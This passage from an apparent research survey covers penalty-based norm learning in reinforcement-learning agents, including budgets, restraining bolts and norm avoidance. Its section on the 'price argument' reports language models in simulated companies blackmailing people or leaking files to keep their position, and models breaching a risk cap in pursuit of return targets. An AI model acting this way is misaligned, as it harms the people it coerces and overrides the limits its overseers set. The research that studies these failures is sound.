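Each violation triggered a penalty of 10 points. In the plain version the episode continued after a violation, while one stricter version ended it at the first violation and another at the fourth. The weight sweep multiplied the penalty by 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3 or 10. The Lagrangian agents had budgets of 0.5, 1, 2 or 4 violations per episode on average. Singh and colleagues trained every variant with three random seeds, for a total of 183 runs of a billion steps each. They tested all agents in a version of the game that counted violations without penalising them, so the returns below contain no penalties.

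| Training on No Killing | Average return | Episodes with a violation | Violations per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 37.1 | 95% | 7.3 |
| Weight 0.1 (λ = 1) | 35.3 | 76% | 3.0 |
| Plain penalty (λ = 10) | 31.8 | 1% | 0.02 |
| Lagrangian, average budget of 0.5 | 34.3 | 48% | 1.6 |
| Budget of one in each episode | 34.2 | 56% | 1.7 |
| Budget of zero in each episode | 30.9 | 0% | 0.01 |

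Near-complete compliance lowered the return by about 5 to 6 points, or roughly 15%, whichever method produced it. Ending the episode after violations made little difference to the return, since the three versions of the penalty all finished between 31.5 and 31.9.

Singh and colleagues estimate that each additional violation of No Killing gains the agent about 2.5 points. At weight 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 × 10 = 1 point per violation, less than the gain, and most episodes still contain a violation. The plain penalty of 10 points is four times the gain, and violations almost disappear.

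A penalty of 1 point still more than halved the violations per step, although the share of episodes with a violation fell only from 95% to 76%. Most of the reduction therefore came from repeat kills. Singh and colleagues also found that allowing two or four kills per episode instead of one brought no extra return, and concluded that the first kill is the main temptation. In both No Killing and the orchard with the 13-apple option, a small penalty removes the later, less profitable violations but not the first.

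This pattern also means that 2.5 points is probably too low an estimate of the compliance threshold, which depends on the largest gain per violation. Episodes in the tests lasted about 330 steps, so the Lagrangian agent committed roughly half a violation per episode. It earned 2.5 points more than the agent with the plain penalty, or about 5 points per violation. This figure is rough because it comes from only three seeds, but a penalty of 10 is well above it.

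The other two dilemmas are less informative about the effect of the penalty weight. On Sustainability, the unpenalised agent took about five units of wood too many per episode, and each extra unit was worth only about 1.1 points. Proportional Force provided no test, because the unpenalised agent broke that norm only about once in 70,000 steps.

This is a single-agent study in one game. The cows and bats are part of the environment, and no other learner loses reward when the agent kills them. The results show how much return the agent loses by complying, but not whether a group would gain from its compliance.

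### Why equal averages can hide different worst episodes

With a fixed penalty per violation, the total penalty depends only on the number of violations, not on how they are spread across episodes. One agent may commit one violation in every episode, while another commits none in half of its episodes and two in the rest. Both lose λ per episode on average, so if their task returns are equal, they score the same at any penalty weight. A Lagrangian constraint doesn't distinguish between them either, because it limits the average number of violations.

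Singh and colleagues therefore trained some agents on a score for the whole episode:

U = g × R − ρv

Here R is the episode's task return, v is its violation count and ρ is a small penalty per violation. The factor g stays close to 1 while the agent is within its violation budget and drops almost to 0 once the agent exceeds it. With a budget of one violation, a penalty of 1 and a return of 34, an episode scores 34.0 with no violations, 32.9 with one and −1.9 with two. Because g applies to each episode before any averaging, good episodes cannot make up for a bad one.

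Such a score can also reach compromises outside the convex hull. In the orchard with the 11-apple option, a budget of one entry and ρ = 0.5, staying out scores 10, one entry scores about 10.5 and two entries score about −1, so the agent does best to enter once. With ρ = 1, one entry would score slightly less than 10 and the agent would stay out. The charge within the budget therefore has to be smaller than the gain from an allowed violation. Singh and colleagues had this problem on Sustainability, where their charge of 1 almost equalled the gain of 1.1 and the agents made little use of the budget.

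When trained on U, the agent received the change in U after each step as its reward. Without discounting, these rewards add up to the episode's score. The best action depends on how much of the budget remains, so the agent's observations included the return and penalties accumulated so far.

On No Killing, the agent with a budget of one violation per episode broke the norm in 56% of episodes but exceeded its budget in only 0.4%. The Lagrangian agent, with almost the same return and violation rate, broke the norm in 48% of episodes and did so more than once in 1.3%. The two agents' averages over their worst tenth of episodes were close, at 1.04 violations for the budget agent and 1.14 for the Lagrangian agent.

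The agent trained at weight 0.1 looks much worse, as 13.8% of its episodes exceed one violation and its worst tenth average 2.20. Singh and colleagues describe this comparison as generous to the weighted agent because its return is a point higher. But that agent also commits nearly twice as many violations per step, so part of the difference in the worst episodes reflects its higher average. The Lagrangian agent is the closer match, and the difference in the worst episodes is small in that comparison.

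The gap was wider in Sustainability. At an average return of about 34.5, the budget agent averaged 1.14 violations in its worst tenth of episodes and the Lagrangian agent averaged 3.73. The budget agent exceeded one violation in 10% of episodes, compared with 55% for the Lagrangian agent. The budget agent's two figures are consistent only if most of its bad episodes came from one of the three seeds, and the researchers report that one seed collapsed.

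A control run rules out the possibility that the budget agent did better simply because it observed its own record. Singh and colleagues gave the same information to an agent with an ordinary weighted penalty, and its worst episodes stayed about as bad as those of other weighted agents. They attribute the budget agent's improvement to the score. They also tried fitting the score to examples from trained agents instead of writing it by hand. On Proportional Force, where no example contained more than one violation, the fitted score ranked some episodes with three violations above episodes with one.

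*Saute RL* (2022) also adds information to the state to enforce a budget within each episode, but in a different way. In CarGoal, its agent had an average safety cost of 0.22, and even the 99th percentile was 0. The plain Lagrangian method averaged 16.65, with a 99th percentile of 64. A version with a damped multiplier lowered the average to 13.72 but raised the 99th percentile to 83. All these agents had task scores between 2.81 and 2.91. The measurements were taken during training, so they include mistakes the agents made while still learning.

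### Ranking the norm above the task

Thresholded lexicographic Q-learning, the ranking method Neufeld tested in Pac-Man, uses the task objective only to choose between actions that are equally good under the norm.

Neufeld proved that the size of the penalty does not affect which policies count as compliant. Raising the penalty for every violation from 1 point to 100 multiplies the norm value of every policy by 100, so the order of the policies stays the same. The designer can therefore use −1 throughout.

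The drawback of ranking compliance above task reward is that the agent will give up any amount of reward for any reduction in expected violations, as it would under an infinitely large penalty weight. On the orchard's slippery paths, it prefers a policy that never slides into the closed corner to one that does so once in a hundred episodes, even if the safe policy collects nothing.

Neufeld's larger Pac-Man maze has too many states for a table of values, so the agent had to estimate the values from a few features of the game. Under the ranking, Pac-Man stayed at its starting position, where it could not eat a ghost. The weighted penalty gave a usable compromise, with the agent winning 91.9% of its games. It ate about 0.03 ghosts per game and had an average score of 1,228, compared with 1.67 ghosts and a score of 1,546 for an agent without a penalty.

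The penalty of −1 for every violation also does not reflect severity. Suppose an orchard agent should stay out of the closed corner but, if it does enter, should at least avoid the saplings. Neufeld's detector can assign the same penalty whether or not the agent avoids the saplings, because entering the corner already breaks the main rule. The agent then has no reason to avoid them. Neufeld suggests graded penalties as a possible remedy, but the designer would have to choose their relative sizes again.

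### Scaling rewards by reputation

Varys, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), in *HAVA*, keep the trade-off but tie its size to the task reward. The agent carries a reputation w between 0 and 1. A positive task reward r becomes w × r, and a negative one becomes (2 − w) × r, so an agent with no reputation earns nothing from good outcomes and loses double from bad ones. A violation lowers w at once, and each compliant step raises it again by

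α(eʷ − 1) + 0.001

up to a maximum of 1. The designer chooses α, which sets how quickly the agent recovers its reputation. Multiplying all task rewards by ten changes every total by the same factor and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, which is not true of a fixed penalty.

Varys and colleagues illustrate the method with a grid world where an agent loses 1 point per step and earns 100 at the goal. The social norm is to keep off the lawn, and stepping on it reduces the agent's reputation to zero. In this example, they calculated the discounted return, after scaling by reputation, for three given paths and did not train agents.

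| Compliant steps needed to restore reputation | Worst trespass | Lesser trespass | No trespass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (α = 10) | 86 | 76 | 67 |
| 5 (α = 5) | 15 | 75 | 67 |
| 8 (α = 1.6) | −7 | 73 | 67 |
| 9 (α = 1.2) | −8 | 27 | 67 |
| 10 (α = 1) | −8 | 6 | 67 |

The best path changes in jumps, as in the orchard with the 13-apple option. The agent gains most from the worst trespass only when its reputation recovers in four steps. If recovery takes five, an agent that commits this trespass reaches the goal with a reputation of 0.26 and collects about 26 of the 100 points before discounting. The lesser trespass is then best until recovery takes nine steps, when the compliant path becomes best. The compliant path is worth 67 however long recovery takes, so the designer can lower α until that path is best.

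How much reward an agent loses for a violation depends on the timing. An agent that steps on the lawn just before the goal loses nearly all of the reward, while one that does so early may recover in time and lose only a few points. If most of the reward comes at the end, recovery must be slow to deter early violations. Varys and colleagues accept that finding α will probably take some experimentation. Where actions are continuous, the designer must also choose a tolerance for small deviations.

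One experiment tested trained agents at a simulated road junction, where the norms for acceleration came from simulated human drivers who finished after 217 to 225 time steps. With α = 10 or 0.5, the agent drove too fast and finished after about 200 steps. With α = 0.1, which requires 45 compliant steps for a full recovery, it finished after about 225 steps on average. A statistical test found no significant difference between its speeds and those of the drivers, but this does not prove that they match.

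Besides reputation, this test used a filter in the simulator to enforce traffic rules and safe speeds. The filter replaced any forbidden action with the nearest permitted one. When Varys and colleagues removed it and left only the learned social norms, the agent crossed the junction without stopping for other traffic, even at α = 0.1.

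## Why do some penalised agents fail to learn the norm?

When a penalty is above the compliance threshold, the best policy has no violations, but training may end with a worse policy. The threshold comes from comparing finished policies. An agent has to find those policies by trial and error, and the penalties it receives along the way influence what it tries next.

In NormGym, a simulated café with a hidden rule, Li and colleagues give the newcomer 10 points for each of two goals, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving. They deduct 0.1 points per step, 5 per collision and 20 per violation. One violation therefore cancels the reward for both goals. The penalty is also larger than anything a shortcut can save, since a test episode lasts at most 100 steps and step deductions total at most 10 points. Breaking the norm never raises the newcomer's score if a compliant route to both goals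 exists, and a planning program given the norm found such a route in every test episode.

### Agents that stood still

Li and colleagues trained deep Q-networks (DQNs), which carry out Q-learning with a neural network instead of a table of values. They trained a separate network for each of the 50 norms, for a million steps each, and tested two variants: a plain network (MLP) and one with extra layers for reading the map (CNN). They then repeated the training without penalties. In the table, task success is the average share of the two goals reached, and joint success is the share of episodes in which the agent reached both goals without a violation.

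| Network | Penalties in training | Task success | Joint success |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | no | 100.0% | 6.7% |
| MLP | yes | 10.7% | 8.0% |
| CNN | no | 98.3% | 8.7% |
| CNN | yes | 16.0% | 12.7% |

The penalties removed most of the agents' task success and barely raised joint success. In 150 test episodes per variant, the MLP had two more jointly successful episodes and the CNN had six more. Li and colleagues trained each network only once per norm, so differences this small may be due to chance.

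The runs without norm penalties also had no collision penalties, so some of the fall in task success may come from agents avoiding other customers. A run with only collision penalties would separate the two effects, but the study does not include one.

Both penalised variants chose to wait on about 55% of test steps, and in roughly a fifth of episodes they waited the whole time. Li and colleagues suggest that this waiting may explain the low task success. By the end of training, the average total reward per 200-step episode was −25.4 for the MLP and −20.8 for the CNN, close to the −20 that an agent gets for standing still throughout.

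Large penalties do not always have this effect. Singh and colleagues' Craftax agents complied almost completely and kept most of their return, but they trained for a billion steps, a thousand times as many as the DQNs.

### How early penalties discourage exploration

Suppose a newcomer needs 30 steps to reach both goals. A trip without violations earns 20 − 3 = 17 points, while standing still for 100 steps loses 10. The newcomer will break the norm on the way while it is still learning. A trip with one violation totals −3, which is still better than standing still, but a trip with two totals −23. If its attempts average more than 1.35 violations, it does better to stand still than to try again. A compliant trip would score far higher than either, but the newcomer has not found one yet.

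An agent that waits then doesn't get the experience it needs to find the compliant route. A DQN explores by sometimes taking a random action, and Li and colleagues lowered the probability of doing so from 100% to 5% over the first 300,000 steps. At 5%, an agent that rates waiting highest has a 1% chance per step of making any particular move, because it chooses randomly among five actions. The chance of making three particular moves in a row is one in a million, and most routes take more than three moves.

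A larger penalty makes the problem worse, even though it leaves the best policy unchanged. At λ = 100, the beginner does better by waiting if it averages more than 0.27 violations per trip.

Li and colleagues also tried giving the agent 6 points during training for each step closer to its goal and deducting 6 for each step away. Task success rose to 39.0% for the MLP and 54.7% for the CNN, but joint success was 8.7% and 7.3%, no better overall than before. The agents completed the task more often but still didn't learn the norm. The extra reward favours the shortest route, and every test episode was designed so that this route breaks the norm. The reward also leaves out the discount factor, so unlike potential-based shaping, it isn't guaranteed to keep the best policy the same.

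### Penalties that arrive late

A penalty that arrives some time after the violation is hard to trace to the act that caused it. Q-learning moves its estimate for each action towards

r + γ × (the estimated value of the best next action)

so information about a penalty travels backwards one step at a time. Suppose the detector in the orchard reports an entry to the closed corner five steps late. After the first visit, only the action that coincided with the report looks bad. After the second, the action before it does too. In the basic method, the agent has to repeat the same path six times before its estimate for entering the corner changes at all.

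Even then, the estimate may not change. The formula assumes that the agent will continue with the action it currently rates highest, so the penalty doesn't affect estimates further back while any untried action along the path still looks harmless. The agent first has to learn that none of these actions avoids the penalty. DQNs speed this up by learning repeatedly from stored experience, but they still update the estimates one step back at a time.

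Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026), in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, trained Pac-Man agents under norms that differed in when the penalty arrived. For a ban on eating ghosts, the penalty comes with the act, and 2.5 million steps were enough for a deep Q-network (DQN). Another norm required Pac-Man to eat a ghost before the score reached 100. The penalty for missing this deadline typically arrives as Pac-Man eats an ordinary food pellet, which is not itself forbidden. The DQN needed 20 million steps to learn this norm, and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which adjusts the policy directly, needed 10 million. The delay probably explains only part of the difference between the norms, because catching a ghost is also harder than leaving it alone.

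Delay does not explain the failures in NormGym, where the penalty follows the forbidden move at once.

### Norms the agent cannot observe

An agent cannot follow a norm reliably if its observations leave out something the norm depends on. One NormGym rule allows customers to sit only if they have already visited a marked zone. The DQN observes the current positions of everyone nearby and its own last move, but has no record of earlier moves. Two newcomers beside the same chair can therefore have identical observations even though only one is allowed to sit. If half of the newcomers who reach the chair have visited the zone, sitting earns 10 − 0.5 × 20 = 0 points on average. The network learns this average and applies it to both kinds of newcomer.

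Missing history can explain only a few of the failures. At least three of the 50 norms depend on moves that the network has no record of. But the 16 queueing norms depend on where agents stand, which the network does observe, and neither penalised variant achieved joint success on them in any test episode. Most of the successes came from the 12 norms governing which places an agent may enter, where the MLP reached 33.3% and the CNN 44.4%.

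Poor observations can also make an agent avoid permitted acts. In one of the Pac-Man tests, the norm forbade eating the orange ghost but allowed eating the blue one. The PPO agent ate the blue ghost 1.82 times per game without a penalty, but only 0.73 times with it. Neufeld and colleagues think that PPO had trouble using the features it was given to tell the ghosts apart. The DQN agent, with the same features, kept eating the blue ghost about 1.9 times per game.

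### Language models that infer the norm

Li and colleagues also tested language models on NormGym, but did not train them on the penalty. They told each model in the prompt that it would lose 20 points for a violation, but not what the norm was. Each model spent 200 steps in the café, where it could watch the other customers and the red marks on offenders, and kept a written guess about the norm. In the test episodes, it had to act on its final guess.

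The best of the models tested, Claude Opus 5, reached a joint success of 55.3% and a task success of 95.7%. It inferred the norm from context, so this result does not show that penalties teach norms better to larger networks. GPT-5.6 Sol's joint success rose from 44.0% to 90.7% when the researchers told it the norm, so most of its failures came from not identifying the norm.

The models revised their guesses mainly after being penalised themselves. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly concluded that customers had to keep their distance from members of other groups. Over the next 56 steps, other customers made 173 moves that contradicted this guess without being penalised. The model changed its guess only after it was penalised for one of its own moves.

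Training a smaller language model did little to improve its performance in the full game. Li and colleagues rewarded a four-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL for choosing compliant and efficient actions. Its share of correct choices on norms it had not trained on rose from 26.0% to 55.7%, but its joint success in the full game rose only from 0% to 2.0%. Also training it to judge other agents' moves raised joint success to 13.7%.

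### Exceptions, deadlines and secondary duties

Some norms depend only on the current state. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) gives the example of a rule that fences must be white. A red fence breaks this rule, whatever happened before. For such a norm, a detector can examine the current state and deduct a fixed amount from the reward.

Other norms do not reduce to a fixed penalty per act. *Norm Compliance for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Neufeld, 2023) criticises earlier work on ethical learning agents for largely ignoring these complications, which deontic logic, the logic of obligations, has long studied.

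If a norm forbids agents from entering a corner of the orchard except to water the saplings, a fixed penalty for every entry also deters the permitted visits.

An agent can miss a deadline without doing anything forbidden. If agents must return a ladder before dark, an agent violates the norm by not returning it in time.

In logic, a contrary-to-duty obligation is a secondary duty that applies only after an agent has broken another duty. For example, an agent inside the closed corner should at least avoid the saplings. A single penalty for entering the corner cannot enforce this secondary duty.

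### Restraining bolts

In *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024) deal with such norms by giving the agent a record of the relevant history. They adapted the restraining bolt, a technique that De Giacomo and colleagues introduced in 2019.

The designer describes each violation in a logic that can express the order of events, for example "the merchant was at home and did not reach the market before sunset". Software turns this description into an automaton, a small machine with a few states that switches from one to another as events occur. For the deadline at the market, the automaton

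1. starts in a neutral state;
2. switches to "duty pending" when the merchant is at home;
3. registers a violation if the sun sets before the merchant reaches the market.

The agent observes the automaton's current state along with the state of the game, so two merchants in the same place can act differently if only one still has a duty to fulfil. Each time an automaton registers a violation, the trainer subtracts that norm's penalty weight from the reward. The automaton then resets so that the next violation is also penalised. Ordinary Q-learning can maximise the resulting reward.

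The extra memory makes the learning problem larger. In the worst case, the number of game states is multiplied by the number of states in each automaton, so ten norms with two-state automata would multiply it by 1,024.

### The pacifist merchant

Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan tested the method on a merchant agent that gathers wood and ore on a small map and sells them at a market. Bandits attack in dangerous areas. The merchant can fight them off, hand over its goods, or try to escape, which always fails in this version. An agent trained without norms takes the route with the most resources and fights the bandits.

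The "pacifist" merchant has two duties. It must stay out of dangerous areas, with a penalty of 5 for each breach. If bandits attack it in one, it must hand over its goods, with a penalty of 120 for failing to do so. The researchers forced the merchant to keep moving towards the market, so it could not avoid the first dangerous area. It lost 5 points there regardless, but it learned to hand over its goods and avoid the penalty of 120. It could avoid the second area, and it learned to stay out even though the route through it offered more resources. A penalty of only 5 is enough because entering also leads to an attack, in which the merchant either gives up its goods or loses another 120 points.

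Without the reset, the first breach would have left the merchant with no further reason to avoid the second area for the rest of the episode.

The method handles exceptions by refunding the penalty. In another test, the merchant lost 100 points for cutting wood but got them back if it had no wood, and it learned to cut wood exactly once. In a third test, it lost 50 points for missing the deadline at the market, and it took a shorter, less profitable route to arrive before sunset. Neufeld and colleagues illustrate each test with a single route on one small map, so the results show that the method can work but not how often it fails.

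### Why rewarding compliance can backfire

The original restraining bolts rewarded the agent for satisfying a rule. Under a ban on cutting wood, the agent would earn this reward at every step where it had not broken the ban, even with no tree nearby. In experiments, Neufeld and colleagues found that agents prolonged their episodes to collect more reward.

In a small example with a discount factor of γ = 0.9, r is the reward for each compliant step. A merchant in a dangerous area can continue to the market without cutting the wood, cut the wood and continue, or stay put and make 15 futile attempts to escape. The first option beats the second only if r exceeds 103.1, and beats the third only if r is below 60.0, so no value of r makes it the best of the three.

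With a penalty for cutting wood, the lower limit is still 103.1, but the upper limit disappears because staying put no longer earns anything. Leaving the wood alone is then worth about 75 points and staying put about −10, however large the penalty.

### What later work adds

The penalties of 5 and 120 came from trial and error. In *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2025) compute the smallest sufficient penalties with the convex-hull method from ethical embedding. For the pacifist merchant, these are 2.9 and 67.7.

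The designer can also rank norms that conflict. In one test, the merchant was supposed to reach the market before sunset and, as a lower priority, avoid dangerous areas. Every route to the market led through a dangerous area. When the merchant had only the norm against entering dangerous areas, it circled near its home until time ran out, much like the NormGym agents that waited. With both norms, it crossed the first dangerous area and avoided the second. The penalty was 15.5 for missing the deadline and 57.5 for entering a dangerous area. The higher-ranked norm has the smaller penalty, presumably because the merchant also earns its money at the market.

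This version keeps a separate value estimate for each norm, so a designer can suspend a norm and reinstate it without retraining the agent. The drawback is that finding the penalties for the two conflicting norms took about two and a half hours and up to 256 GB of memory, even on this small map.

Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler therefore searched for the Pac-Man penalties by trial, testing 100 combinations for each set of norms. They fed the automata's states and the game features into a neural network. To choose among the resulting policies, they added up the game score and the compliance with each norm, scaled to be comparable. Each norm had ten times the weight of the norm ranked below it. A large improvement on a minor norm can therefore outweigh a slight loss on a major one, which a strict ranking rules out.

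Secondary duties also worked in this larger game. One set of norms required Pac-Man to eat a ghost before the score reached 100, forbade eating ghosts, and required it to give up a turn after eating one. The DQN agent ate 0.86 ghosts per game and had no recorded violations of the duty to give up a turn.

With only the first two of these norms, the same penalties led to very different behaviour in the two learning methods. The PPO agent missed the deadline in about 4% of games, ate about one ghost per game and won 82% of its games. The DQN agent missed the deadline in 41% of games and won only 18%. The researchers had chosen the penalties for PPO, which may have put the DQN at a disadvantage. In at least half of its games, the DQN agent neither ate a ghost nor reached 100 points, so the deadline never arrived and the agent received neither penalty. This is norm avoidance, which the next section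 discusses.

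## Does a penalty remove selfishness or only make it costly?

By itself, a penalty only lowers the reward for selfish conduct. The agent's task reward still depends only on its own gains, so the same conduct can become worthwhile again if the gain from it exceeds the penalty.

Suppose a trainer sets λ = 4 for entering the closed corner of the orchard, and the violation count falls. Three different agents could produce the lower count:

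- an agent that enters less often than before;
- an agent that has stopped entering but would start again if the corner offered more apples;
- an agent that stays out however many apples the corner offers.

The violation count cannot separate the last two agents, because both score zero. A short test may not separate them from the first agent either, because an agent that violates the norm in 1% of episodes has an 82% chance of committing no violations in 20 episodes.

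An agent that never enters the corner may still be selfish. It may strip the trees in the rest of the orchard without regard for the other pickers.

### What the penalty leaves in place

In the penalised reward, r′ = r − λc, the penalty λc is subtracted from the task reward r but does not change r itself. An apple from the closed corner adds 1 point to r at every penalty weight λ, just like an apple from anywhere else.

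In the orchard with two options, λ = 4 is twice the compliance threshold. If the trees in the corner recover, two entries bring the total to 20 apples instead of 14. After penalties, entering yields 20 − 8 = 12 points, more than the 10 for staying out. The threshold has risen to 5, so the penalty no longer deters the agent.

The formula also has no term for the other agents, so the apples they lose don't affect the agent's reward. In the earlier example of the thin patch, picking one apple prevented three more from growing. A penalty for picking it would subtract the same λ from the agent's reward even if the act harmed nobody.

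A penalty can therefore guarantee at most the second outcome, and only if λ is above the threshold and the agent finds the best policy. Whether an agent resumes its violations depends on how it can find out about the larger gain. An agent that is still learning can discover it by trial and error. An agent with a frozen policy can respond only if it can observe the gain and has learned in training to enter when it makes such observations. If it cannot see how many apples hang in the corner, it will stay out whatever they are worth, even though going in would now score higher on the training objective.

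### The price argument

Baum and colleagues argue that this limit applies to every norm that training teaches through reward. Their argument has four steps:

1. Training shapes a policy only through the reward it assigns to behaviour.
2. A reward can represent a norm only as a cost of violating it, which they call a price. It cannot remove an action from the options that the agent weighs.
3. An agent that weighs gains against costs will violate the norm whenever the gain exceeds the price.
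4. Agents in real use face gains that exceed any price their training attached.

It follows that such agents will sometimes break norms that no gain should justify breaking, even when someone is certain to notice.

Baum and colleagues give the example of an email agent that negotiates a deal for its user and must keep the user's messages confidential. For someone who holds this norm, closing the deal is no reason to disclose a private message, though another norm may still justify disclosure, such as when the message reveals a threat to someone's safety. A reward function loses this distinction because it puts the deal and the disclosure on the same scale, so the reward for a valuable enough deal outweighs the penalty for disclosure. Baum and colleagues call this loss "flattening". They find it in Lagrangian constraints too, because the multiplier is a penalty weight that training raises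 or lowers.

Penalties also depend on detection, as *Norms at a Price* (Baum, Binkytė and Jahn, 2026) had already pointed out. Training penalises only violations that someone notices, so it cannot show how an agent behaves when nobody would notice a violation.

The fourth step is the easiest to dispute. In a closed game without chance, the designer can make it false by setting the penalty above the largest possible gain. But Baum and colleagues are considering agents that pursue goals over long periods in open settings. Trainers can raise the penalty for violations they see in training, but they cannot match the penalty to stakes that never occur in training. The argument is therefore much stronger for an email agent than for a grid game.

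As evidence, Baum and colleagues cite Lynch and colleagues (2025), who tested sixteen leading language models in simulated companies. A model could keep its position or achieve its goal only by harmful means, such as blackmailing someone or passing on secret files. Every developer had at least one model that sometimes did so, and two models resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs. The models' reasoning included statements that the act was unethical. This is consistent with a penalty that a large gain outweighs, but the result does not show how large a penalty training had attached to blackmail. Baum and colleagues also note that the scenarios left no harmless route to the goal, so the figures do not show how often such conduct occurs in ordinary use.

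### Can an agent learn to refuse at any price?

A trained agent may refuse in more situations than its reward requires. Suppose a trainer sets the penalty at λ = 4 in episodes where each entry to the corner gains 2 apples. The rules "never enter" and "enter only if entry gains more than 4 apples" produce the same behaviour and reward in every episode. Training cannot favour either rule, and the agent may learn the simpler one, "never enter".

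Baum and colleagues concede that "something constraint-like might emerge inside the network", but nothing in the training objective selects for it. Their claim is about what training favours, and they leave open which policy a particular run produces.

The range of gains in training affects which rule training favours. If some episodes offer 6 apples per entry and λ stays at 4, the rule with the exception earns more than the one without, so training selects the exception. If λ is 10 in the same episodes, never entering is best in all of them. Even then, a rule that allows entry for 12 apples would earn just as much in those episodes. A designer who hopes for general refusal should therefore train with a wide range of gains and a penalty above the largest, although a penalty that high can discourage exploration.

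There is weak evidence that models generalise in this way. *MoralReason* (2025) describes work by Tennant and colleagues (2024), who used moral rewards to train a language model in game-theoretic scenarios. The model carried what it had learned over to similar scenarios, but *MoralReason* cautions that the long training and the similarity between the training and test scenarios make it hard to establish how far it generalises. Testing the model on a similar game also doesn't show how it would behave in the same game with a larger gain.

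Ling, Han and Wang (2026), in *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm*, found that some language models that refused a user's request to break a rule still broke it when pursuing a target. They tested eight models on simulated economic tasks, including managing a portfolio with a cap on how much of a risky asset the agent could hold. All eight models kept to the cap when the user asked them to breach it. When they had only a return target and nobody asked for a breach, two models broke the cap in 92% and 94% of the actions they took, and two more did so in over 30%.

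More encouragingly, Baum and colleagues report that later models scored zero on the blackmail test after Anthropic trained them on fiction about ethical AI and on documents based on its constitution, which sets out the norms for its models. This training does not penalise violations, so the second step of the price argument does not apply to it. If the result holds outside the test, it supports teaching norms by means other than penalties.

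### Priority orderings, and norms for which a price is enough

A strict priority ordering, like the ranking Neufeld tested in Pac-Man, prevents a large gain from outweighing the norm. Baum and colleagues accept this, but object that the same considerations then take priority in every context. They add that practical methods apply the ordering only within a tolerance.

In *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Benoît Alcaraz gives an example with a tolerance. An agent has three actions with these estimates:

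| Action | Expected violations | Expected task reward |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 10 |
| b | 1 | 20 |
| c | 0.2 | 15 |

Under a strict ordering, the agent chooses a. With a tolerance of 0.3 violations, it treats a and c as equally good under the norm and chooses c for the extra 5 points. An advantage of 0.1 points would have been enough, because the norm has no weight within the tolerance. The agent would not choose b for any reward, because b falls outside the tolerance.

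For many norms, a penalty that gains can outweigh is enough. Baum and colleagues accept that a driver in a hurry may occasionally pay a speeding fine, and they think a self-driving car should trade small risks against progress. But when a norm protects particular people from being used for someone else's ends, as confidentiality does, they think an agent should not count the gains from violating it at all. They also include rules against exceeding granted permissions, tampering with oversight, and taking irreversible actions without the required approval.

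The apple quota is closer to a speed limit, because it protects a shared stock and a rare extra apple does little harm. For this kind of norm, the designer can set the penalty equal to the harm. Picking an apple from the thin patch leaves the other eleven agents with 2.75 fewer apples in total. At λ = 2.75, a selfish agent picks it only if its own net gain is larger than their loss. Its objective is still selfish, but in this decision it chooses as an agent that counts everyone's apples equally would.

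### Norm avoidance

An agent can sometimes get the benefit of violating a norm without violating it, by making the norm inapplicable. This is norm avoidance, and the Pac-Man agent whose deadline never arrived is an example. Alcaraz compares it to what people did when they adopted dogs during the COVID-19 lockdowns partly because dog owners could go outside.

He observed it in a simulated taxi on a ten-by-ten grid. The taxi earned 45 or 50 points for picking up a passenger, depending on where it stopped, and 100 for completing the trip. While carrying a passenger, it lost 1 point per step at normal speed and 0.5 points per step at high speed. It lost no points for steps without a passenger. The norm forbade speeding unless the taxi was late, and a taxi carrying a passenger in the evening counted as late.

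The taxi learned to wait until evening and then drive fast. It scored 140.5 points, the maximum, without any violations. This total fits a pick-up worth 45 points and nine fast steps with the passenger. At normal speed, those nine steps would have lost the taxi 9 points instead of 4.5, so waiting gained it about 4.5 points.

No penalty weight would have stopped the taxi from exploiting an exception to the norm, because its violation count was already zero. The taxi ranked compliance strictly above reward, but it still used its task reward to choose between that route and one that respected the norm's purpose.

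Simply penalising every use of an exception would also catch a driver who is late through no fault of its own. Alcaraz therefore accepts acting against a norm that has lapsed in broadly two situations:

- something other than the agent caused the norm to lapse, and no compliant route leads to the goal;
- the agent caused the lapse while pursuing another goal by compliant means, and had no other compliant way to reach that goal.

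To apply these criteria, the agent learns separate estimates of whether an action will make a norm lapse and whether it will lead to conduct against the norm, lapsed or not. An agent is responsible for a lapse if it chose an action that made the lapse more likely than another available action would have. Alcaraz then compares three priority orderings:

- Lex first avoids violations, then avoids acting against norms whose lapse the agent caused, and finally maximises reward.
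- Lex-C adds two objectives ahead of reward: reaching as many goals as possible, and then avoiding conduct against any lapsed norm.
- Lex-O resembles Lex-C but excuses a lapse that the agent caused on a compliant route to another goal.

He tested them on six small deterministic problems. The table shows which methods chose the behaviour he considers correct, alongside an agent that only maximises reward.

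| Situation | Reward only | Lex | Lex-C | Lex-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A car may use the pavement because the road is blocked, and there is no way round | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| The same, but with a longer way round | no | no | yes | yes |
| An agent uses less shared energy than it should so that it may buy from the national grid | no | yes | yes | yes |
| An agent uses less shared energy to help its neighbours, and may then buy from the grid | no | no | no | yes |
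| A tram departs late so that it may speed | no | yes | yes | yes |
| A tram waits for more passengers at a busy stop, then can either speed or shorten the next stop | no | yes | yes | yes |

Alcaraz built these problems around the conditions in the definition, so they illustrate it more than they test it. The fourth case depends on judgement. He thinks the agent should help its neighbours and then buy energy, but accepts that others may disagree, and they could use Lex-C instead. Lex-C and Lex-O need the designer to mark which states are goals. None of the methods covers two agents that create exceptions for each other.

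### Selfish acts that the penalty does not cover

A penalised agent can also switch to a selfish act that no norm forbids. Suppose the orchard agents have the time-out beam, and an agent that uses it to remove a neighbour collects 13 apples while the neighbour loses 5. The norm covers only the closed corner, and an agent has time in each episode to use the beam or go to the corner, but not both.

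| Policy | Individual return | Total at λ = 0 | Total at λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays out and leaves the neighbour alone | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Enters the corner twice | 14 | 14 | 6 |
| Removes the neighbour | 13 | 13 | 13 |

Without a penalty, the agent enters the corner. A penalty of λ = 4 leads it to remove its neighbour instead, which is also selfish but which the detector does not count.

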